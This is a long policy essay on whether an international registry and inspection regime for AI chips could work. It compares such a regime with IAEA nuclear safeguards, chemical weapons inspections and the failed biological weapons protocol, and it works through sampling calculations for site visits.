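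However, a chip's keys can be stolen. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on training large models, stresses that nobody should be able to change the identity burned into a chip, and calls for protection against attacks that extract its encryption keys. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard for IAEA equipment. A registry would provide some of that evidence, because its records would show when two devices used the same identity.

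### How chip records go wrong

Errors can start with the choice of what to count. Nvidia mostly sells its Blackwell packages in racks of 72, arranged in pairs with an ordinary processor for each pair. Clerks could correctly record the same rack as one machine, 36 modules, 72 chips or 144 dies, since each package holds two of these pieces of silicon, but their records would not match. A registry probably has to track packages, since a package is the smallest unit an owner can install, sell or replace. A record of servers would become inaccurate as soon as a technician moved a working part from one server to another.

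Before packaging, chip production has something close to a bulk-accounting problem. A factory prints many dies on each wafer, and some of them don't work. If a factory made 1 million dies of which 80 per cent worked, but reported that only 79 per cent did, it could hide 10,000 good ones. The remedy is to count faulty dies as items too, and to have someone confirm that they are destroyed. A hidden die would also need scarce memory and a packaging plant to be of use, so inspectors could compare the number of finished chips with memory purchases. Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that factories would make unregistered "ghost chips". If they did, instruments on the production line or undeclared purchases of materials could reveal them.

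Repairs then change the stock in every data centre. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. The fleet was fairly small, and replacement rates may differ elsewhere. At the same rate, owners of 10 million chips would replace 45,000 a year. Each replacement needs at least two entries, one for the old chip and one for the new. The faulty chip may go back to its supplier for repair and return to service with a different owner.

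Repairs also make it harder to use seals as the IAEA does. At a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, technicians in a data centre with 100,000 chips would open a machine to replace a chip more than once a day, whereas a reactor core can stay shut for 18 months. Seals on single racks would last longer, because a rack of 72 chips would need one replaced only about every three years, but technicians would also have to open the rack to replace power supplies, cables and other parts.

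Resale spreads the chips among owners who may never have dealt with the manufacturer. Avellar and Grunewald describe a chain from chip designer to server builder to distributor, with only a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips, so they have little reason to track a chip after the first sale. Every further sale adds a point where the record can fail, and American officials may be unable to inspect a foreign buyer's books.

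Scrapping is a small problem now, but it will grow. Epoch AI estimates that a data-centre GPU typically lasts between three and six years. If chips last six years, nearly all of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would leave service by the end of 2031. Reporting a working chip as scrapped is also the easiest way to remove it from the records. Shavit's proposal would open an investigation whenever one owner reports that many chips have disappeared or been destroyed beyond recognition, but thousands of small owners who each lost a few chips would not trigger one.

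Bankruptcy is a harder case because most of the main registry proposals depend on the current holder to report changes, and none of them discuss what happens when that holder fails. A bankrupt cloud company may have dismissed the staff who kept its records, and a lender may take its chips or a liquidator may sell them in lots. Making the last holder responsible for missing chips does little once that holder no longer exists. A workable registry would need to bind liquidators and lenders too, for example by making a sale invalid until the buyer had registered the chips.

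### What a small error rate leaves in doubt

Clerical errors in a chip registry are the equivalent of measurement errors in nuclear material accounting. If 0.1 per cent of the records were wrong in a registry of 10 million chips, about half the number shipped by the end of 2025, 10,000 chips would be in doubt.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 10,000 running at 40 per cent of that speed would complete 10^25 calculations in about a month. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. Colossus in Tennessee, one of the largest clusters, has at least ten times as many chips.

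Most of the 10,000 chips with doubtful records would probably be in the right country, with a mistyped serial number or an out-of-date address on file. They would also be scattered among many owners, and someone would have to gather them in one place to build a secret cluster. If 5,000 of the doubtful records belonged to one small company, that would be suspicious even though the total was normal.

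Another difference is that investigation can resolve a doubtful chip record but cannot reduce the reprocessing plant's 80 kg of uncertainty. Rechecking the plant's ledger would not help, because the true amount was never known more precisely. An official can settle a doubt about a chip by asking the last registered holder to produce it and having it answer a challenge. Ten thousand such checks would be tedious, but each would have a definite result.

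Even so, a chip registry would need to be about as accurate as nuclear accounting. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is 0.1 per cent of the reprocessing plant's yearly 8 tonnes, and 10,000 chips are 0.1 per cent of the registry. If governments worried about clusters of 1,000 chips, they would need 99.99 per cent of the records to be correct. They have not agreed on a threshold number of chips, so a registry has no equivalent of the 8 kg that nuclear inspectors use to judge how much error matters.

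Errors also build up if nobody corrects them. If a registry gained new mistakes in 0.1 per cent of its records each year, about 0.5 per cent would be wrong after five years, or 50,000 chips out of 10 million. Physical stocktaking prevents this in nuclear accounting because each period starts from the stock the operator found. A chip registry would need physical stocktaking too. How often inspectors would have to take part is a separate question, which depends on sampling and staffing.

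### The registry proposals

The proposals would all give each chip an identity and record who has it. They differ in where the record starts, what it contains and who keeps it. The table lists the main events in a chip's life and the rule that at least one proposal would apply to each.

| Event | Who reports or acts | What the record would contain | Where proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip makers and factories | Output, technical specifications, sales | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
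| Transport of wafers and dies | Each holder in turn | Who has them; the last holder answers for losses | Shavit |
| Registration of the finished chip | Chip maker | Serial number and cryptographic identity | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Sale or resale | Producers, sellers and resellers | The transfer | Sastry and colleagues; Belfield |
| Arrival at the final owner | Not specified | The chip's identity, tied to that owner | Shavit |
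| Planned move | The state | Notice at least 14 days ahead | A 2025 draft treaty |
| Damage | Not specified | An update to the chip's entry | Shavit |
| Destruction | The state | Destruction only under oversight | The same draft treaty |

Shavit proposes counting chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. An international group of governments could monitor their production lines, for example with cameras on key machines, to learn how many chips exist. Packaging happens at more sites, so the wafers and dies would have to travel under secure custody. When a finished chip reached its final owner, its identity would go into a directory that both inspectors and owners trusted. Shavit argues that data-centre operators are well placed to report transfers, because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and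 cooling. Individuals who bought a few chips could be exempt as long as their share of the total stayed small.

Sastry and colleagues emphasize sales more. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. They cite as a precedent the American rule that a business must report cash payments of more than $10,000. They also warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the ledger, and suggest limiting it to certain chips, or to large quantities, where it would reveal less about individuals.

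Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which states would agree not to use advanced chips for excessively risky training. The first phase would be a chip registry, which governments could start with little more than identifiers and sales reports, without waiting for new hardware. Later phases would add random audits and security features on the chips themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates two records that the other proposals tend to combine. A supply registry would show how many advanced chips each factory made, their specifications and who bought them. Inspectors would compare it with the factory's own logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. A chain-of-custody record would then track each chip's later owners, location and declared use. The separation is useful because inspectors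 could check the custody records against the registry's total. If factories had shipped 1 million chips and the custody records contained 990,000, inspectors would know that 10,000 had never been entered.

The same paper suggests keeping some of these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to prevent anyone from secretly changing old entries. This would stop an owner from rewriting a chip's history, but not from entering false information in the first place. The paper's other proposals address that risk more directly. An automatic warning would be sent when a chip registered to one laboratory reports from another region, and customs officers would seize unregistered chips.

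The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the strictest rules. Each country would have 120 days to find and list its larger groups of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. The overseeing body could demand custody records, and both countries in an international transfer would have to coordinate the route and receipt with it. These rules would replace a worldwide search for chips with a count at known addresses, at a high cost to the owners. The deadline is also very tight. If the number of chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would rise by about a sixth before the deadline.

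Several of these designs lack two strengths of the nuclear system. The IAEA compares every shipment with a receipt, but a registry that receives reports only from sellers has no buyer reports to check them against. Requiring buyers to confirm delivery would take little effort and would expose many errors within days. The nuclear system also legally requires each state to keep its own account. An international chip registry would probably need national registries beneath it, since a government can license and fine companies, which an international body usually cannot do.

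### What governments and outsiders know now

No public registry of AI chips exists. Avellar and Grunewald describe a central registry as something that BIS, the American export-control agency, has yet to create. BIS already receives export filings and licence applications, which give quantities and buyers, but these show what companies have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds today. They also don't cover chips that American companies sell to American owners at home. The general record-keeping rules for exporters do not require inventory logs. BIS requires them only from data centres abroad that it has approved in advance under its Data Center Validated End User programme. These data centres must also report twice a year, and their logs and reports are the nearest American equivalent of a nuclear plant's ledger.

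The gap affects inspections as well as statistics. To confirm that the right chips are in a building, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. Without one, the inspector might notice that a building is too small to hold the thousands of chips shipped to it, but could not tell if a few hundred were missing.

Outsiders have to estimate even the total number of chips sold. Epoch AI's sales estimates have roughly twofold ranges, so a chip with a central estimate of 1 million sales might have sold anywhere from 700,000 to 1.5 million units. That range is many times larger than the 10,000 chips left in doubt by the imaginary registry.

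Estimates of chip numbers can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, based mainly on the size of known data centres and assumptions about how much of the supply they used. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. For Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, two analyst firms estimated about 700,000 and 800,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would explain much of the gap.

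These intervals reflect how little companies publish, not how well they know their own stock. Amazon presumably knew how many Trainium2 chips it had when outsiders overestimated the number by more than a million. Cloud companies often bill customers by the chip-hour, so they already need records of which customers are using which chips. The operator of a reprocessing plant, by contrast, can disclose all its records and still not know to within tens of kilograms how much plutonium passed through. The largest chip owners could probably give a government a much better count than any that now exists, if the government had the power to demand one and a way to check it.

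## How many inspections would chips need?

Inspectors can check a count of chips without looking at every chip. They can ask to see a random sample from the owner's list, and if enough chips are missing, the sample will probably include a missing one. The number of visits depends on how small a loss governments want to detect, how quickly they want to detect it, and how many buildings hold the chips. The IAEA's workload gives an idea of how much an international inspectorate can manage.

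### What the IAEA manages now

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's safeguards statement for that year. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of verifications has hardly changed since 2018, when there were 3,011 at 1,314 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The same report gives a 24 per cent increase in the amount of nuclear material under safeguards since 2010.

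An IAEA brochure from about the same time, on the American Nuclear Society's website, puts that material at 212,814 significant quantities, so the agency was making roughly one verification for every 70 bombs' worth of material. It manages with so few partly by concentrating on the material closest to being usable in a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff work out the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and how long each would take. The agency checks short routes, and those that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium, most often and most intensively. It has applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and almost all have had the same number of visits as before or fewer.

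Visits still take a lot of time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023. That is about 4.7 days per activity. If an inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, 14,000 days of visits would take 140 people. New inspectors take a six-month course. In the year to June 2025, 11 people completed it and another 11 began it.

The IAEA had 2,562 staff and a regular budget of €432 million in 2024, according to its annual report. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about as much in half a day. The IAEA's budget covers its work on nuclear safety, medicine and agriculture as well as inspections. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head warned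 that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Most AI computing power is in the same two countries, so a chip inspectorate that relied on national contributions could face the same problem.

### How large a sample must be

Suppose a list contains N chips, of which D are missing, and inspectors choose n chips at random. Any particular missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all D missing chips escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. If inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing the diversion, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for the sample size:

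n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

If inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting that chips are missing from a list of 10 million, β is 0.1. They need about 2,300 checks if 10,000 chips are missing, about 23,000 if 1,000 are missing, and about 228,000 if 100 are missing. To have the same chance of detecting a single missing chip, they would have to check 9 million.

Unless very few chips are missing, the number of inspections needed is close to 2.3 divided by the share of chips missing. If 10,000 chips out of 10 million are missing, that share is 0.1 per cent, and inspectors need to check about 2,300 chips. A list of 1 million chips with 1,000 missing needs almost exactly the same sample. Similarly, a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one.

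A longer list does require a larger sample if the dangerous number of missing chips stays the same. If 10,000 chips are missing from a list of 20 million, the missing share is only 0.05 per cent, and the sample doubles from 2,300 to 4,600. Newer chips are also faster, so a hidden cluster of a given power needs fewer of them. To keep detecting the loss of the same amount of computing power, inspectors would have to enlarge the sample about as fast as the world's total computing power grows. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, 2,300 checks would become about 14,000 after two years.

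Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of this problem because very few items may be enough for a bomb. If any two containers in a store of 1,000 together held a significant quantity, inspectors would have to check 684 for a 90 per cent chance of noticing that two were missing. This is one reason seals are so useful to them. A hidden cluster large enough to worry a government would probably need thousands of chips, and random checks would detect a loss of that size much more easily.

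Inspectors would also find mistakes in the records. If 0.1 per cent of the entries were wrong, a sample of 2,300 would contain two or three errors on average, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one even if nobody had taken a chip. They would have to follow up on almost every sample. Investigating two or three chips is manageable, but a sample of 228,000 would require about 228 investigations.

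### From chips to site visits

An inspector can check many chips in one building, so the number of visits depends on how the chips are spread across sites. There is no full count of sites, but suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the 10 million chips are in 200 large data centres with 40,000 chips each, and the other 20 per cent are in 20,000 small sites with 100 chips each.

A random sample of 2,300 would then include about 1,840 chips in the large data centres, or nine per site, so inspectors would have to visit nearly all 200. The other 460 chips would almost all be at different small sites. That makes roughly 660 visits, about a fifth of the IAEA's number in 2025. At 4.7 days per visit and 100 field days per inspector, the work would take about 30 inspectors. This estimate is probably too high, since checking one chip in a small server room should take much less time than a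 nuclear inspection.

Three changes to the invented figures for sites would each leave the total number of visits below half the IAEA's load. If the small-site chips were in 50,000 buildings instead of 20,000, inspectors would still visit only about 460 of them, because the sample would contain the same number of chips. If small sites held 40 per cent of the chips, the total would rise to about 1,100 visits. If the large-site chips were spread evenly over 1,300 data centres, the estimated number run by hyperscale companies, the total would be about 1,440.

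The number of visits needed rises quickly for smaller losses. Inspectors would need about 4,300 visits to detect 1,000 missing chips and about 18,200 to detect 100. Almost all of the extra visits would be to small sites, because inspectors would visit the same 200 large data centres in both cases and check more chips there to detect the smaller loss. To detect 100 missing chips, they would have to visit nine out of ten small sites every year.

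Inspectors could not safely reduce the load by visiting fewer small sites and checking every chip at each. Suppose 100 small owners had each sold their entire stock, 10,000 chips in all. To have a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one of those 100 sites among 20,000, inspectors would need about 455 visits, however many chips they checked at each. Fewer visits would work if thieves had instead taken one chip from each of many owners.

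Another option is to exempt small sites, as Shavit's 2023 proposal would do for individuals with a few chips. In this example, exempting all the small sites would cut the number of visits to 200, but it would leave 2 million chips unchecked, enough for 200 clusters of 10,000. Exempting only owners with fewer than ten chips would be much safer, provided those owners together held few chips.

### Checks by country and by month

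The 660 visits give one result a year for the whole world. Governments would probably want a separate result for each country, as the IAEA gives now, and might want to know about a loss sooner. The table shows how many visits several stricter requirements would take, with the same 10 million chips and 90 per cent chance of detection. The last column compares the visits with the roughly 3,000 verification activities the IAEA carried out in 2025.

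| Loss to be detected | How often | Chips checked a year | Site visits a year | Compared with the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Yearly | 2,300 | 660 | 0.2 times |
| 1,000 chips | Yearly | 23,000 | 4,300 | 1.4 times |
| 100 chips | Yearly | 228,000 | 18,200 | 6 times |
| 10,000 chips | Monthly | 27,600 | 7,900 | 2.6 times |
| 10,000 chips | Monthly at large sites, yearly at small ones | 22,600 | 2,900 | About the same |
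| 0.1% of the chips in each of 50 equal countries | Yearly | 114,000 | 13,900 | 4.6 times |

Getting a separate result for each country need not take more checks. To detect the loss of 10,000 chips from a country with 1 million, inspectors would need about 230 checks. Ten such countries would need 2,300, the same as a single worldwide sample. The number of checks rises if governments want to detect the same percentage loss in every country, because each country then needs a sample of nearly 2,300, however few chips it has. Fifty countries would need about 114,000 checks in total.

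That would be a poor use of inspectors. In a country with 50,000 chips, they would check about 2,250 to find a loss of 50, and 50 chips would make a very weak cluster. The IAEA uses the same significant quantity in every country, because a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium wherever someone builds it. A chip inspectorate could similarly use a fixed amount of computing power for every country, once governments had agreed on the amount.

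Monthly checks have a clearer justification. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). It allows more time for material that needs more processing before it could go into a bomb, up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Chips need no such processing, so someone who stole 10,000 H100s and already had a building with power and cooling could switch them on at once and train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations in about a month. Inspectors who came once a year could easily discover the theft only after the model was finished.

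The mixed schedule in the table is closer to how the IAEA treats sensitive and less sensitive material. Inspectors would visit each large data centre every month and inspect a sample of the small sites once a year. This would take about 2,900 visits a year, roughly as many as the IAEA already makes across more than 1,400 sites. Most visits would be to buildings with permanent staff and good records, where cameras or remote checks might later replace some inspections. However, a group of small owners could sell 10,000 chips and remain undetected for most of a year.

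### Checking what chips have done

A chip in its declared rack may still be used for forbidden work. Shavit proposes checking for this by sampling. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep records of the training that produced those weights. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a random set of chips and ask the developer to account for them.

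The same formula applies, with D now meaning the number of chips that hold a trace of the forbidden training. If a developer used 10,000 of the 10 million chips and all of them saved a snapshot, 2,300 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot. If only half did, inspectors would need 4,600 checks. To hide the run, a developer might use 1,000 chips for ten months instead of 10,000 for one. Inspectors who checked 2,300 chips every month would still have a 90 per cent chance overall of catching it.

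This method requires features that chips do not yet have. Ansari reviews a related idea, a counter that records a chip's calculations and that the owner cannot alter. H100s already contain performance counters, but these are designed for debugging, and someone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. By then most of the oldest chips would be out of service, so the delay matters more than the existing stock of chips.

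Cloud companies' own records are available now, and they cover electricity use and network traffic as well as chip-hours. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software used signals of this kind to recognize AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. The tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work. The records also cover only the chips that cloud companies rent out, so inspectors would still have to visit a firm that keeps 100 chips in its own basement.

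### What a sample cannot find

Sampling from a declared list cannot find chips that are missing from the list. If an owner has 50,000 chips and lists 40,000, every chip in the sample will be in its place, and a larger sample will not reveal the other 10,000. Sampling would also miss smuggled chips if the registry did not include them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

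The IAEA has the same limitation and reports it openly. In 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 95 states with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, according to Sada El-Balad. The difference depends largely on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In 2018 the agency made 183 visits with no more than 24 hours' notice, and sometimes only two hours'. It also compares declarations with satellite images and trade data, and tests dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

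Chips leave no such traces in dust, but they use electricity and give off heat. Ansari considers both already usable for roughly detecting large data centres, for example from electricity records or infrared images. Neither signal distinguishes AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often such methods raise false alarms. The methods also work less well for smaller sites. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need around 13 megawatts, a large load for a supposed warehouse. A hundred need about 130 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings use.

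A registry that starts at the factory would list some of these otherwise undeclared chips before their first owners received them. Someone would later have to present each chip for inspection, and a random check could reveal that it was missing. This would not help with chips sold before the registry began or made in factories outside it.

Inspectors could therefore check enough chips to detect the loss of 10,000 from a reliable list. This would take less work than the IAEA's existing inspections, and would still be feasible with monthly visits to the large data centres. The objection that there are too many chips to inspect is much stronger for small sites, where finding small losses would take thousands of visits, and for undeclared chips, which extra visits to declared sites would do little to find.

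## Does private ownership prevent inspection?

Any estimate of the number of site visits assumes that inspectors can get in. Private ownership does not necessarily keep them out. A company that owns a data centre has trade secrets and customers to protect, whereas a state can order its own nuclear staff to let inspectors in. But private companies have also owned nuclear material for about sixty years, and inspectors visit their plants. The chemical industry accepted international inspectors too, although the drug industry opposed a similar plan for biology, which failed.

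### Who has owned nuclear material

From 1946 the American government had a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that produced it, which Congress ended in stages. A 1954 act let companies build and run reactors under a government licence, but they had to lease the enriched fuel. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let them own plutonium and enriched uranium, and required private ownership of power-reactor fuel from mid-1973. Anyone who holds these materials still needs a licence and must let government inspectors examine the material, the premises and the records.

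Western Europe kept public ownership of fissile material, but mostly as a legal formality. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a fierce dispute between 1955 and 1957 among the six founders of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, over whether it should own all fissile material and control the supply. French negotiators argued that a monopoly was the best way to share the material fairly and control its use. Article 86 of the treaty, in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), makes these materials the Community's property. Article 87 gives companies an unlimited right to use and consume what they have properly acquired, subject to safeguards and a few other duties. Any gain or loss in the material's value goes to the holder.

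An electricity company in Spain has nearly all the rights of an owner over its nuclear fuel except legal title. Inspectors' powers come from a different part of the Euratom Treaty. Under Article 81, Euratom inspectors may enter at any time, and if a company resists, the European Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce the inspection. A government that took legal title to every AI chip would gain little without a similar right of entry, and if it had that right, it would hardly need the title.

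The IAEA has inspected private plants since its early years. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes the agency's first inspection at a reprocessing plant, in August and September 1967. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through a plant at West Valley in New York State, run by a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services. Less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. Today the agency's inspectors visit the reactors of Japan's private electricity companies, Cameco's conversion plant in Canada and Westinghouse's fuel factory in Sweden.

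These companies are not parties to any agreement with the IAEA. The model for such agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use in its territory or under its jurisdiction, whoever owns it. The state then has to make its companies comply through its own laws.

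### What the nuclear industry feared

Governments were uneasy about inspection long before they had to impose it on private firms. Fischer writes that the idea of foreign officials entering what were then the world's most advanced industrial sites shocked many governments, which feared industrial and military espionage. The IAEA's first rules for inspectors, in 1961, gave a state at least a week's notice of most visits, a veto over each inspector and the right to choose the inspectors' routes into and out of the country. By 1965 the IAEA had also committed itself to protecting commercial and industrial secrets.

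Most countries that bought American reactors and fuel at first objected strenuously to IAEA inspectors. They preferred the American inspectors they already knew to strangers who might come from a hostile country. The United States overcame the objections because its partners depended on it for nuclear supplies and many of their contracts were due for amendment. A government that controls the supply of AI chips has similar leverage.

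The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the commercial problem worse because it required inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but not in the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain. West German and Japanese companies would have to admit inspectors, some of them perhaps from competing countries, while their American rivals would not. Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that the industrial states feared this unequal treatment would hold back their economic and technological development. They had a strong bargaining position because Japan and Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspection would involve.

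A committee of nearly 50 states worked out the terms in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. Many of the ideas came from West Germany's nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, whose scientists had studied how to track material through a plant by measuring it at a few places. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wanted a system that would not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He proposed dividing the fuel cycle into blocks. Inspectors would check the flow of material between blocks without intruding on the normal work and trade secrets inside them.

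### What INFCIRC/153 requires

The committee's main concession to industry was the "strategic point". On a routine visit, inspectors may see the records and go only to places agreed in advance. They choose these places from the plant's design so that measurements there together give them all the information they need. In a fuel factory, the points might include the store where uranium arrives, the scales that weigh it and the store from which finished assemblies leave. If one step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself.

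The confidentiality rules are also strict. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may have to read sensitive design documents in the country instead of taking copies to Vienna. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state or company. Its governing board and safeguards staff may receive specific details only as far as their duties require.

INFCIRC/153 also limits the time inspectors can spend at each facility. For a reactor, the maximum is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, but never less than 450. E is the plant's stock or yearly output, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. A plant that separates 8 tonnes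 of plutonium a year could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days, enough for several inspectors to be there all year.

A looser formula, 100 + 0.4 × √E, applies to a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year from 4 per cent enriched uranium. Its uranium counts as 1,600 effective kilograms (E), so the maximum is 116 days of inspection. The state and the agency can pool these allowances among plants of the same kind. The square root also favours large plants, because the maximum rises more slowly than output.

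The industrial states got only part of what they wanted. Japan first proposed that the IAEA check only whether each state was running its accounting system, not whether the system's findings were true. The Euratom governments later told their negotiators to seek an arrangement in which Euratom would inspect and the IAEA would make spot checks. Fischer reports that the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that the agency make its own measurements, and both Japan and the Euratom governments had to accept this. The agency can also seek a special inspection beyond the strategic points, but it needs the state's agreement or a decision by its board that the matter is urgent.

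These limits, which protect companies' secrets, can also keep inspectors from discovering a government's secret work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working secretly on enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear site they had visited regularly. On those visits, they had gone only to the places Iraq had declared and had found the material it had declared. This failure led to the Additional Protocol.

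The United States and Britain tried to answer the complaint about unfair competition by offering to open their own civil plants to inspection. The American offer covered all nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). Such offers remain voluntary, so safeguards in the recognized nuclear-weapon states apply only to what each government chooses to submit, according to a fact sheet from International Information Programs.

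The nuclear treaty exempted some states from compulsory safeguards, which weakens it as a precedent for AI more than private ownership does. Japan and West Germany show that a government can open its private industry to international inspectors. For chips, the governments that would need to do this are mainly those of the United States and China, which have most of the AI computing power and both of which the treaty exempted.

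### Chemical plants and drug plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to the United States and China on the same terms as to everyone else. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks ordinary commercial plants because many of their products could help to make a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Almost 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year, enough to reach about one site in twenty, and it went more often to plants with more dangerous chemicals.

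Companies get 48 hours' notice of an inspection if their plants handle chemicals like thiodiglycol, and five days' notice if they make less sensitive ones. The convention also allows a state to demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. During these visits, a procedure called managed access lets the host remove confidential papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned or controlled substance is present. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2024.

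The American chemical industry supported the convention. Its trade association had advised the negotiators and helped to organize trial inspections, which let companies find out how much inspectors would learn. Companies also stood to lose exports if the United States did not join, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year. Even so, Congress attached conditions in 1998. The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors may not take samples out of the country for analysis.

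The drug industry took the opposite view of inspections for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits, including some to sites chosen at random. The American drug companies' association opposed random visits, arguing that a visitor could learn valuable production methods or take a company's microbes, and that a visit could make an innocent firm look suspect. It was more willing to accept investigations where there was specific evidence of a violation.

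In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The US negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The drug industry's resistance was therefore only part of the reason, and the Bush administration might have rejected the protocol even without it.

Inspection puts trade secrets at greater risk in the drug industry than in the chemical industry. A chemical inspector can test whether a listed substance is present, and a few grams of an ordinary product are worthless to a competitor. But a few cells of a drug company's production strain may be enough to grow the whole stock. Biological equipment is also harder to judge, since a fermenter that makes vaccine one week could make a weapon the next, and staff can sterilize it in between. AI data centres pose both kinds of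 problem. Counting chips is similar to chemical inspection, while the trained models on those chips are like the drug company's microbes, because anyone who gets a copy has the whole model.

### What inspectors would find in a data centre

An inspector who only counts chips needs to see very little. Even the number of chips is a business secret, because competitors could use it to work out a company's capacity, but the IAEA handles similar figures about nuclear plants. Most of the 1971 rules could be adapted to data centres.

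| Rule in INFCIRC/153 | Possible version for a data centre |
|---|---|
| Routine access only to strategic points | Access to racks, loading bays, the spare-parts store and power meters, but not to offices or screens |
| A separate accounting area around a secret process | A locked hall where inspectors check only the chips that enter and leave |
| Sensitive design documents stay in the country | Network plans and model weights stay on site |
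| Inspectors may not operate the plant | The company's technicians open machines and run identity checks |
| Inspection time grows with the square root of E | A site with 100 times as many chips gets 10 times as many inspector-days |

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping a hall of 10,000 chips for a day would cost $480,000. Under the nuclear rules, each side pays its own ordinary costs, but the agency refunds extraordinary expenses that it has requested and agreed to in advance. A chip inspectorate that had to pay for lost computing time would probably prefer to check the chips' identities while they were running.

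Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because it involves customers' data. Under one proposal that Ansari reviews, each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning when the total reached some fraction of a legal threshold. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among several companies, unless the companies shared their totals. Belfield suggests that auditors could send coded questions to random chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing about the computation except that the chip was in use.

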